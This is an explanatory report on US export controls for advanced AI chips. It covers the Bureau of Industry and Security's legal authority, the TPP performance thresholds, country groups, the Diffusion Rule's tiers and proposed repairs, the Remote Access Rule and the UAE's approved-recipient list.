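# Country-Group and Entity-Based Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips

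## How US export controls decide who needs a license for AI chips

Export controls require sellers to get a government license before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to decide who may buy its most powerful AI chips, meaning data-center processors above a set level of performance, such as Nvidia's H100, and the servers that contain them. Sales to most countries still need no license, but sales to about 45 countries do, according to Legal 500's briefing *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Sellers also need a license to supply companies based in China, or owned from there, wherever those companies operate.

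The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules, decides license applications and pursues violations. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Before that, US export controls rested on a law for international emergencies, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. BIS handles civilian goods that also have military uses, including AI chips. The State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Treasury runs financial sanctions.

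The 2018 act also lets BIS issue rules without the usual published draft, comment period and delay before they take effect. BIS did this in July 2026 with a rule improving the UAE's standing. The rule took effect on July 10, the same day it went on public display, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

### Why the rules reach chips made and resold abroad

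A data center in Malaysia might buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, which are made in Taiwan, from a distributor in Singapore. US rules can cover that sale even if no American takes part, because US jurisdiction depends on the chip rather than the seller. The Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over anything physically in the United States, anything of US origin wherever it is, foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts or software (for some goods, any amount), and certain foreign goods that are the "direct product" of US technology or software.

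That last category, the foreign direct product rule, matters most for AI chips. A leading chip factory in Taiwan depends on American software and machines, and under the rule that dependence is enough to put the finished chip under US control. CSIS judged that the December 2024 version, which BIS wrote for chipmaking equipment, counts nearly every chip in the world as US-origin. The rule now applies to AI chips regardless of destination. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept that worldwide reach in November 2026 even as it formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 rule that had sorted all countries into three tiers and that BIS never enforced.

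BIS's power under the 2018 act covers goods, software and technology, and computing power rented over the internet is arguably none of these. According to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that supplying computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also backed a bill in Congress to extend its authority. In November 2026 it issued the Remote Access Rule without the bill. The rule covers data centers that serve Chinese and other restricted companies, and it is unsettled whether the 2018 act authorizes it.

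### Licenses, exceptions and the measure of a chip

A chip can be subject to US export rules without needing a license. The exporter first finds the item on the Commerce Control List, which lists advanced AI chips under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. It then checks the destination, the recipient and the intended use. If any of these triggers a requirement, the exporter needs a license (written permission from BIS) unless a license exception applies. An exception is a standing permission in the regulations for anyone who meets its conditions.

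One exception, dating from October 2023, covers less powerful data-center chips and the strongest consumer chips. Instead of applying for a license to ship them to China, a seller notifies BIS before the first shipment. On the 25th calendar day after BIS registers the notice, the seller learns whether it may use the exception.

When an exporter must apply for a license, BIS's published policy usually sets a starting point for the review. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse it. A presumption of denial reverses that default, and case-by-case review has no stated default.

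The performance limit is based on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Since October 2023, data-center chips with at least 4,800 TPP have been in the strictest class. An H100 has about 16,000. A smaller chip with at least 1,600 TPP is also in that class if its performance per square millimeter is high enough. BIS added this density test because buyers could otherwise have gotten the same computing power by buying more small chips.

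TPP can also measure the computing power of a whole data center. The Remote Access Rule applies when a data center gives restricted companies more than 12 million TPP, or 750 H100s at a rounded 16,000 TPP each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives 760, which is consistent with a less rounded TPP for the H100, and describes that as a very small cluster.

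### The country groups

US export rules sort countries into lettered groups, and a country can belong to several at once. Roughly, the A groups are for partners and the D groups are for countries that raise a specific concern. Six of these groups matter for AI chips.

| Group | What places a country there | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A:1 | Membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on controlling arms and dual-use technology (BIS leaves out Malta, Russia and Ukraine) | Japan, Germany |
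| A:5 | No published test; close partners | Japan, Germany, India, and the UAE since July 2026 |
| A:6 | No published test; partners with somewhat fewer privileges | Israel, Singapore, Taiwan |
| D:1 | National security concerns | Kazakhstan, Vietnam |
| D:4 | Concerns about the spread of missile technology | Saudi Arabia, Qatar |
| D:5 | A US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran |

In BIS's official table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the A:5 and A:6 columns are numbered but not described. In practice, they mark which countries can use a broad license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, in full for A:5 and in a narrower form for A:6. When BIS moved the UAE into A:5, it cited military and commercial ties and the UAE's own export controls, but another government could not tell from these reasons what it would have to do to join.

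BIS copies the membership of D:5 from the State Department's list of arms embargoes, and if the two differ, the State Department's version governs. A change in arms policy toward a country can therefore change that country's access to AI chips. The Vanguard USA counts 22 members in the group.

A:1 matters mostly to chipmakers. Factories need a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless the company that designed them has "approved" or "authorized" status. A designer can be "authorized" only if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in an A:1 or A:5 country (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Israel is in neither group, so designers headquartered there cannot be "authorized."

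### How controls on China spread to the Gulf and Central Asia

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out the first AI chip controls, which targeted China. They required a license for advanced chips and computers containing them, and also restricted chipmaking equipment. BIS argued that AI models trained on such chips could help China design weapons, run its military and conduct surveillance. BIS soon extended the controls to Macau.

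Within a year BIS had found two gaps in the controls. The first was that US designers, including Nvidia, were selling Chinese customers chips that fell just under the limits and were nearly as good for training AI models. According to CSIS, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one of these chips, the H800. The second gap was outside China. BIS cited credible press reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad.

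BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) addressed the first gap with new performance limits. It addressed the second by extending the license requirement from China and Macau to every destination in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. From November 17, 2023, the requirement covered the Gulf states through D:4, and Vietnam and the Central Asian republics through D:1. It did not cover Israel, which is in D:4 but also in A:6.

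The country groups were a slightly poor fit for controlling AI chips. Qatar, for example, is in D:4 because of missile technology and was there before its data centers became a concern. BIS used the groups because of the risk of diversion, meaning that chips would pass through these countries to users in China whom the rules were meant to exclude. But Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore were in none of these D groups, so buyers there kept ordering without a license. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of BIS's Remote Access Rule, added all four and Brazil as countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

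BIS did not set out to refuse the countries it brought in during 2023. It mostly wanted to see the transactions. What happened to an application depended on where the chips were going and on who owned the buyer. For the most powerful data-center chips, the October 2023 rule worked like this:

| Chips going to | Buyer with no D:5 or Macau parent | Buyer based in, or owned from, a D:5 country or Macau |
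| --- | --- | --- |
| China, another D:5 country or Macau | License; presumption of denial | License; presumption of denial |
| Other D:1 or D:4 countries, such as Saudi Arabia or Kazakhstan | License; presumption of approval | License; presumption of denial |
| Anywhere else, such as Germany | No license | License |

The bottom right cell shows the headquarters rule. BIS wrote it to stop Chinese companies from setting up cloud servers in unrestricted countries and training their models there. It applies when the seller has "knowledge" that the chips are destined for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country.

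### Four ways to write a control

The October 2023 rule combined two methods of deciding who needs a license, and BIS has two others. The four work quite differently, and most of the argument over chip exports is about how to combine them.

Destination-based controls depend on where the chips are going. For example, a seller needs a license to send H100 servers to a bank in Kazakhstan, even if the bank has no ties to China.

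A control by approved recipient sets a general license requirement and exempts named organizations. For example, under the UAE Rule of July 2026, two Emirati AI companies on a BIS list can receive advanced chips without a license, but an unlisted company in Abu Dhabi still needs one. An older version is the validated end user, a company that BIS has vetted in advance.

Entity-based controls depend on who receives the chips. BIS keeps an Entity List of people, companies and institutions that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy interests, and sellers need a license to supply them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that in October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, so foundries needed a license to send them the chips they had designed.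 Listing usually works as a ban, although a license remains possible.

A headquarters-based control depends on who owns the buyer, so a data center in Frankfurt with a Chinese parent needs a license for chips that a German-owned data center in the same city can buy without one.

A company that isn't on the approved list has to apply or wait, even if it is harmless, while a front company registered last month can buy because it isn't on the Entity List. The headquarters rule does not depend on a list, so it also covers the new front company, but only if the seller finds out who owns it.

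The headquarters rule covers shipments "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. In November 2026, BIS said this had always included shipments to someone else's data center if the Chinese company was the indirect purchaser or the main remote user. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advised companies that had violated the rule to disclose the violations voluntarily.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

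Companies that buy thousands of chips want export rules to be predictable, which can mean at least three things. The simplest is that a buyer knows whether it can get the chips. A German cloud company that orders H100s knows it can. For more than two years after October 2023, a cloud company in Beijing could be nearly as sure that it could not.

Another kind of predictability is knowing the procedure: what to file, who decides, on what grounds and by when. Under the 25-day notice, for example, the seller knows when the answer will come but not what it will be. Data centers applying under the Remote Access Rule have little of this predictability, because BIS reviews applications case by case and, as Legal 500 points out, has not given the factors it will weigh. Complexity also makes the procedure harder to know. One commenter on the October 2022 rule told BIS that only a small group of specialists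 could fully understand it, and that other firms would block legitimate trade to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the text.

The third is knowing how long an answer will last, which probably matters most to someone planning a data center that will take years to build and fill. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so even the system's strictest answer was temporary. The list of five countries added in November 2026 can also grow, because the Secretary of Commerce can designate more after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

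When commenters asked for longer delays before new rules took effect, BIS replied that six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stock up on the equipment and parts the rule was meant to deny them. CSIS mentions reports that DeepSeek trained a 2024 model on Nvidia A100 chips stockpiled before the October 2022 controls began, which lends this argument some support. Notice that helps an honest buyer plan also helps a buyer who means to get around the rule, and BIS often cannot tell them apart beforehand. This trade-off is one of several in the dispute over AI chip exports, which is largely about what the United States and its customers gain and lose when access depends on the buyer's country, the company's name, or an official's decision.

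## The case for country groups

Supporters of country groups want the United States to publish one set of rules for the whole world, giving countries in similar positions similar access to AI chips. Buyers could then look up what they are allowed to buy. A government that tightened its own controls or moved away from Chinese suppliers could expect more chips in return, and US officials would have fewer applications to decide. Smugglers would have less reason to move from country to country, because most countries would have limits.

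The fullest version of this idea is the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the rule was meant to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States and closely allied countries while helping American AI spread elsewhere. According to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), the rule's supporters included Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic; Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term; and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

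By May 2025 the Trump administration was preparing to repeal the rule. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) that any replacement should keep the tiers and fix their faults.

### Why officials wanted one general rule

Exports of advanced AI chips to the Gulf had required a license since October 2023, and the largest requests led to long negotiations. G42, an Emirati AI company, had to divest from Chinese firms, remove its Huawei technology and partner with Microsoft before it could get Nvidia chips. Microsoft and the Biden administration were pleased with the result. But the deal took months, according to the Carnegie Endowment's January commentary, and officials thought the process far too cumbersome to repeat for every country.

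A general rule could also mean fewer licenses. Lennart Heim of RAND explained why in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded as the Diffusion Rule came out. Under the 2023 controls, Microsoft needed a license for each shipment to the UAE, and G42 needed its own. Under the Diffusion Rule, Microsoft could get a single authorization and build in most of the world. That would have saved licensing work in the Gulf and Central Asia, where every purchase already needed a license. Buyers in India, Malaysia and Poland had needed no licenses, so the rule could only add to the work there. The overall effect would have depended on how much of the world's demand came through a few big cloud companies, and Heim said better data on this was needed.

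The best-known argument for country groups concerns smuggling. After BIS extended its controls to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling turned up in Southeast Asia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy called this "whack-a-mole" in a May article for the Carnegie Endowment, and predicted that new controls on Malaysia and Thailand would push smugglers on to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. Brazil was one of the five countries BIS added to the license requirement in November 2026, which loosely fits the prediction. But Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis had already said on ChinaTalk in January 2025 that Chinese companies could access advanced chips in Brazil, so smugglers may not have moved there at all, and BIS may just have been slow to act.

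Requiring licenses or reports nearly everywhere would also have shown officials where the chips were. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant in the same discussion, pointed out that BIS has few enforcement staff and no baseline list of the world's data centers, which makes searching for diverted chips hopeless.

BIS also had a reason that did not depend on smuggling. It argued in the preamble to the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that more capable AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or run mass surveillance. If so, it matters who physically controls the largest clusters, even when every chip stays where the seller sent it.

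### How the three tiers worked

The rule (BIS, 2025) required a license to send the most powerful data-center chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. The widest exception was for 18 favored partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. To qualify, a buyer had to be located and headquartered in the United States or one of these places, so an Indian company building a large data center in Germany still needed a license.

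Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5 were at the other end. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them, regardless of quantity, and applied it to companies based there wherever they operated.

Every other country was in the middle tier. BIS did not use its existing country groups to set the tiers, so India was in the middle tier despite belonging to A:5, the group of close partners. A buyer in a middle-tier country could get chips by four routes.

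| Route | Who could use it | Limit in the rule | In H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exception for small orders | Any company without a parent in D:5 or Macau | 26.9 million TPP per company per calendar year | About 1,700 |
| Ordinary license | Same | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or up to twice that if the government gave the US assurances | About 50,000, or up to 100,000 |
| National validated end user | A company that BIS had vetted for one country | Per company and country: 1.58 billion TPP by the end of 2025, 4.27 billion by the end of 2026, 5.06 billion in 2027 | About 100,000, then 270,000, then 320,000 |
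| Universal validated end user | A company based in the US or one of the 18 | At most 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and 25% in all of them | Depends on the company's size |

The H100 figures assume about 15,800 TPP per chip, slightly less than the rounded 16,000. They measure computing power, so a buyer of faster chips could have fewer.

The national limit covered only chips that BIS licensed from 2025 onward. It excluded chips already in the country, small orders and the chips of validated companies. Officials would presume approval until a country reached its limit, then refuse further applications. BIS promised to publish a running total for each country, and its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) described the three-year limits as a roadmap that would "give predictability to industry." BIS declined to set limits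 beyond 2027 because security needs and the AI industry were changing too fast.

The limits were percentages of the company's worldwide computing power. A cloud company that owned the equivalent of 1 million H100s could put up to 70,000 in Malaysia and up to 250,000 across the middle tier. If it used its full 7% in three countries, it had only 40,000 left for a fourth. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. In return, it got one authorization for most of the world, and a decision was generally due within 30 days of a complete application. It then had to notify BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a data center in a new location.

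### Malaysia under the caps

If a Malaysian university orders 64 H100s, the exporter needs no license, because the order is about 1 million TPP, well inside the allowance for small orders. The university signs a statement that it will not pass the chips to a prohibited user and has not used up its allowance for the year. The exporter sends BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. For an order of about 200 H100s, the exporter would also have to notify BIS beforehand.

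A Malaysian company that wanted 10,000 H100s needed a license. BIS required a purchase order with each application, though the order could be conditional on approval, and it generally would not license more chips than the order covered. This made it harder for companies to reserve part of the national limit before they had a deal. The company could expect approval, but five orders of that size would use up Malaysia's limit of 50,000 through 2027, unless the Malaysian government gave assurances that raised it. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the think tank CSIS, Harithas (2025) expected governments to start deciding which projects got chips, since the limit was first come, first served.

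For a much larger project, a Malaysian company would need to become a national validated end user. This route was meant for companies like YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate with a $4.3 billion Nvidia partnership. YTL would have to meet a demanding US government security standard for cloud services, have an outside assessor confirm this every year, and report on its chips twice a year. BIS could inspect its sites. YTL would also have to list its customers, end its reliance on Chinese suppliers of advanced chips and networking equipment, and show that it could verify the chips had stayed in Malaysia, for example by timing signals between them and nearby secure servers.

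The rule was unclear about what the Malaysian government had to do for a company in YTL's position to be approved. For middle-tier applicants, BIS's guidelines for validated companies required an arrangement between the US and the applicant's government. If either government ended the arrangement, the company could lose its status. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS wrote only that it might seek government assurances before approving a company, which Harithas took to mean that BIS strongly encouraged them.

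American cloud companies would participate as universal validated end users. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which Harithas thought would probably put it over the 7% limit. It could have stayed under the limit by building more in the favored countries, but at considerable cost.

The national limit was small compared with Malaysia's planned data centers. Harithas reports a projection that the country's data center capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of it designed for Nvidia's best AI chips. If an H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, the national limit of 50,000 would use only about 75 megawatts. One national validated end user with its full 2027 allowance would use about 480. Malaysia would have needed roughly four such companies, or American equivalents, to use the capacity planned for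 AI. It would have needed even more with newer chips, which do more computing per watt.

The national limit therefore hardly mattered for Malaysia's large projects, which depended almost entirely on how fast BIS validated companies. Harithas pointed out that developers usually borrow heavily to build data centers and need tenants quickly to repay the loans. He expected many to lease to American or allied cloud companies rather than wait for their own approval. This was close to what the rule's designers wanted. According to the Carnegie Endowment's January commentary, officials meant American cloud providers to act as gatekeepers and hoped that trusted local companies would eventually do the same.

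### Objections, and how supporters would repair the rule

The middle tier grouped very different countries together. Harithas noted that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in the same class as Yemen. The tiers also split NATO and the European Union. Counting the United States, 13 of NATO's 32 members were in the top tier and 19 were in the middle, while 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland and the Baltic states were left out of the top tier despite their strong support for US security policy, and several governments complained.

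Harithas inferred that BIS judged countries on friendship and also on whether their export controls and enforcement matched American ones. BIS did not publish any such test. This weakens the claim that country groups treat similar countries alike, because a government could see its tier but could not check whether it belonged there.

Defenders replied, as in the January Carnegie commentary, that the rule mainly affected the few countries with the ambition and ability to build major AI data centers. Harithas thought this missed the point, since telling a country that it is unlikely to win is very different from forbidding it to try. In Carnegie Endowment's May article, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy largely accepted the objection. They proposed adding Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Iceland, much of Eastern Europe and the rest of the EU to the favored group, because they thought these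 countries posed little smuggling risk and were important markets for American cloud companies.

The rule also did not say how a middle-tier country could move to the top tier, though a government could double its national limit by giving assurances. This was an odd omission, since supporters say country groups reward alignment. There were two main proposals for fixing it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted Washington to announce that promotion was possible but not specify the required reforms, to keep its bargaining leverage. Harithas wanted clear requirements. For countries that could not reach the top tier, he proposed a "Tier 2A" with larger national limits and faster validation, open to those that had invested heavily in AI data centers and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly.

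Under Harithas's plan a government could work through a list, while under the Carnegie plan it would have to make an offer and wait for an answer, much as in a bilateral deal. The Carnegie plan keeps the leverage but gives up some of the predictability that is supposed to be the advantage of published rules.

Critics also complained that the rule was too complicated. It took up 41 pages of the Federal Register, and Harithas estimated that export controls had already grown by most of a thousand pages in the previous 30 months. Oracle called it the most destructive rule "to ever hit the U.S. technology industry." Large cloud companies already had lawyers and security certifications, but on ChinaTalk, Goodrich doubted that a small cloud provider in, say, Nepal could get through the validation process. He also wondered whether such a company should be building an AI data center at all.

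Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy conceded that the rule would have created a lot of legal work, and thought some simplification would help. They mainly argued that the problem itself is complicated, since the United States wants to sell chips widely, keep the most powerful clusters close to home and deny chips to China at the same time. Their own proposed changes would not have made the rule much shorter, since dropping the 7% limit would remove one provision, but a special limit for India and a license-free allowance that changes every year would add two.

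Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy criticized that allowance as too generous. They argued that 1,700 H100s a year was more than researchers and small businesses typically need, and that a company could collect many more by setting up several shell organizations. BIS had partly anticipated this by counting purchases against the ultimate parent company, so the scheme would work only if the shells hid their common owner, as shells are usually meant to do. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed cutting the allowance to about 300 H100s and then doubling it every year for three years to keep up with better chips. That would bring it to 2,400, more than the original allowance, which had no built-in growth. Harithas cites an estimate that AI hardware performance doubles only every 1.9 years, so the proposed allowance would also have grown faster than chips improved.

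The most serious objection for the friendly countries affected was that the rule capped their growth in computing power. Harithas calculated that the national limit of 50,000 H100s would allow only about 22,000 of Nvidia's next-generation B200 chips, or 13,000 of the GB300s due after them. The newer chips were more powerful, so a country would get the same total computing power from fewer of them. But with that total capped, it would fall behind the United States, where the largest clusters were growing every year.

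Harithas ranked India second, after Malaysia, among the countries with the most to lose. India had about 3 gigawatts of data centers planned, and the businessman Mukesh Ambani had announced a single campus of the same size. American cloud companies accounted for much of the planned capacity, and their chips would not have counted toward the national limit, which gave India some protection. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy still wanted a higher limit for India, with further increases available through a government agreement. They also wanted to keep the 25% limit on cloud companies but drop the 7% limit, which they thought did little for security, so that the companies could choose where in the middle tier to build.

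These repairs are sensible, but a special limit for India gives every other large partner a reason to ask for one. Each exception makes the list match countries' circumstances better and also makes it look more like a set of separate deals.

### Tiers against the alternatives

Much of the Carnegie case for tiers consists of objections to the alternatives. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy described the Diffusion Rule as a compromise between controlling AI, promoting American exports and using chips as leverage over other governments. They argued that each of the three alternatives to tiers pursued one of these goals too far.

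An administration that cared most about control could require licenses for nearly all AI chips leaving the United States, even for close allies. This would keep as much computing power as possible at home, out of reach of smugglers, spies and foreign governments that might seize a data center. But the United States might not be able to expand its electricity supply fast enough, in which case its companies would need data centers in countries such as Australia, Canada and Norway. U.S. companies would also lose customers abroad. Japan and the Netherlands might respond by easing their own limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China, which could help Chinese chipmakers catch up.

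To promote exports, the administration could repeal the rule without replacing it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that going back to the 2023 controls was reasonable for a while and "far from the worst outcome." But they worried that smuggling through third countries would continue and that officials would still need a policy for the Gulf. If officials removed the Gulf controls too, they thought, data centers would move to countries that offer generous subsidies, flexible regulations and lower wages but do not share American interests.

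The leverage option was to require licenses everywhere and then relax them for governments that offered something in return, such as lower tariffs or less Chinese investment. The objection was mostly that this would take too much staff time. The Microsoft and G42 agreement alone had taken months, and the Biden administration never reached the broader agreement with the UAE that it wanted. Four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) can review each license and vote to refuse it or add conditions. The researchers feared that with thousands of applications and no general policy to guide reviewers, the United States could end up "exporting nothing at all." Officials might also accept too little in return, trading a strategic technology for something like larger soybean purchases. *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, by the law firm Steptoe, raised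 a different concern, that separate deals could fragment the controls and make diversion to China easier.

The United States could still have bargained under a tier system. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted it to press the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and chips, and to press India on trade barriers, smuggling and Russian oil. But most countries would have had a published default while the negotiations went on.

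The argument about staff time is strong against a worldwide license requirement, but the Trump administration did not adopt one. It dropped the tiers, left most countries without a license requirement and negotiated with a smaller number of governments, including the UAE. Deals on that scale need far fewer officials. The smuggling argument is stronger here, because it concerns a policy that controls only a short list of countries, as this one does. Still, no one knows how well the tiers would have worked, and they also had a gap. In the 18 favored countries, a buyer had only to sign a one-time promise not to pass the chips on to companies based elsewhere. BIS required a copy of the promise only for purchases totaling 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. A front company in one of those countries could have bought many chips before BIS heard of it.

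In March 2026, news outlets reported that BIS was considering a rule that would base licensing on how much computing power a company wanted to buy. This resembles the Diffusion Rule's allowances for small and large orders. According to an analysis from Fudan University, BIS withdrew the draft before formally issuing it. The Commerce Department also denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, Tom's Hardware reported in *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

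The broader wish for a steady, published policy has continued since the tiers ended. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan plan their industries around Washington's chip policy and need it to be consistent. That argument supports any lasting rule, not just country groups. The paper is critical of the Diffusion Rule, which it describes as the fullest expression of the belief that America can keep its lead by restricting access to its chips. It argues that this logic is becoming less reliable as AI advances.

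## The case for approving named companies

Country groups treat every buyer in a country alike. A careful cloud company in Kuala Lumpur faces the same restrictions as a front company in the same city, and it can lose access to chips because of what the front company does. Supporters of approving companies by name think officials should assess whoever runs the data center, because the operator decides which customers to accept, who can enter the building and whether the servers stay in it. On this view, the operator should have to earn trust and accept security duties, and should lose its access if it breaks them.

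BIS has acted on this view under both the Biden and Trump administrations. One stated aim of its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule for chip factories, was for the US government to vet companies first, instead of relying on the factories to notice suspicious customers. In the preamble to the UAE Rule of July 2026, BIS wrote about giving "trusted entities in the UAE" access to some of the most sensitive goods it controls.

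Named approvals also let BIS penalize a single company. If a distributor resells chips to China, BIS can revoke its approval without affecting a university in the same city. A single approval can also replace a long series of licenses, which matters to a company filling a data center over several years.

Approving named companies also helps with diplomacy. The United States may want to supply a close partner but not trust every company there. With only country groups, BIS would have to require licenses for sales to either everyone in the country or almost no one. A list of approved companies lets it exempt the buyers it trusts and keep the requirement for the rest.

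### Validated end users, from 2007 to 2026

The oldest system for approving named companies is the validated end user (VEU) program, which BIS created in June 2007, according to its notice withdrawing approvals for chip plants in China (BIS, 2025). Suppliers could send approved companies certain goods without separate licenses. The eligible goods varied by company and never included those that BIS controls because of missile technology or crime. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and other agencies as needed, reviewed the companies.

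It makes sense that so many of the early approvals concerned China. There is little reason to approve a company in advance in a country where most sales need no license. The program is useful where officials distrust the destination but are willing to trust a particular factory.

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the program to data centers. The new version covered non-military goods that a data center needed and that would otherwise require a license, according to Nixon Peabody's *new data center validated end user authorization* (2024). It was open to operators in countries where AI chips needed a license, such as the Gulf states, but not in China or the other arms-embargoed countries of group D:5. BIS kept the original program and renamed it "General VEU."

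BIS put stricter conditions on data centers than on factories. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that approved operators might have to admit US inspectors, and that BIS could bar them from supplying large amounts of computing power to countries or companies of concern. A data center operator could move its chips only to another of its own approved locations, while a company with general VEU status could transfer goods within its country. Sellers had to obtain a certificate from the operator about how it would use the chips and comply with the program.

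The main argument for approving named companies is that approval comes with conditions. Officials usually decide on a license for one sale, before the goods leave, whereas an approved operator has continuing duties and officials can check on it after the chips arrive.

But it isn't always obvious who the operator is. One company may own the building, a second may guard it, a third may own the servers, a fourth may manage the software security, and a fifth may employ the people using the computing power. BIS recognized this in January 2025 when it split the data center program into universal and national versions under the Diffusion Rule, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Vetting only one of these companies would leave part of the data center unvetted.

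In a November 2026 rule, BIS abolished the data center program along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule. Companies like the Malaysian conglomerate YTL could therefore no longer apply to become national validated end users. The general program survived, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The November rule also required a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, but did not create a list that local companies could join.

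BIS exempted buyers in the five countries that are based in the United States or have an American parent. The seller has to report each month what it shipped, to whom, who owns the recipient and how much computing power the shipment contains. The exemption depends on the company, but it involves no vetting, since any American company qualifies. A Malaysian company such as YTL has to apply for a license, and BIS will consider how effective Malaysia's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. YTL could therefore fare poorly in that review because of its government, even if its own security is excellent.

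### How the UAE Rule works

The data center program was still in the regulations in July 2026, but BIS wrote a separate list for the UAE, with its own procedure. The rule has several steps, and the first two have opposite effects.

BIS began by moving the UAE from country groups D:4 and D:3 (the group for chemical and biological weapons concerns) to A:5. BIS was not requiring licenses for chips going to A:5 countries, so the move by itself would have let nearly every buyer in the UAE import chips without a license, except those with parent companies in China or another embargoed country.

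BIS then kept the license requirement for the UAE by name. For the less powerful class of data-center chips, it rewrote the regulation to name the country. For the most powerful class, it relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, which was still in the regulations but which BIS was enforcing only for certain destinations and owners. BIS announced that it would keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE, according to the Federal Register text. For about four months, the control on the most powerful chips going to the UAE therefore depended on a rule that the administration had publicly rejected. In November, BIS replaced this with a license requirement written for the UAE, as Holland & Knight explains.

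Finally, BIS waived the requirement for approved recipients. The waiver applies when the final recipient and all of the end users are UAE government agencies or companies on the list. They do not all get the same treatment:

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips | Other sensitive goods under Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Yes | None |
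| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No license | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No license | No | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX | License, with favorable review promised | No | None |
| Other companies with no parent in Macau or a D:5 country | License | No | None |

Strategic Trade Authorization covers some military goods, satellites and civilian goods with military uses. A wide range of buyers can use it in most A:5 countries, but only approved recipients can use it in the UAE. The eight American companies can use it to bring in data center security equipment, such as thermal cameras, without a license.

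Much of the control's effect comes from requiring that every end user be approved. If Microsoft orders servers for its own data center in Abu Dhabi, the seller needs no license. If the servers are going to an unlisted Emirati company that will use some of them itself, the seller needs one, even if Microsoft uses the rest. A state-owned oil company is also unlisted, because BIS excluded state-owned corporations, along with agencies' contractors and grantees, from its approval of government agencies.

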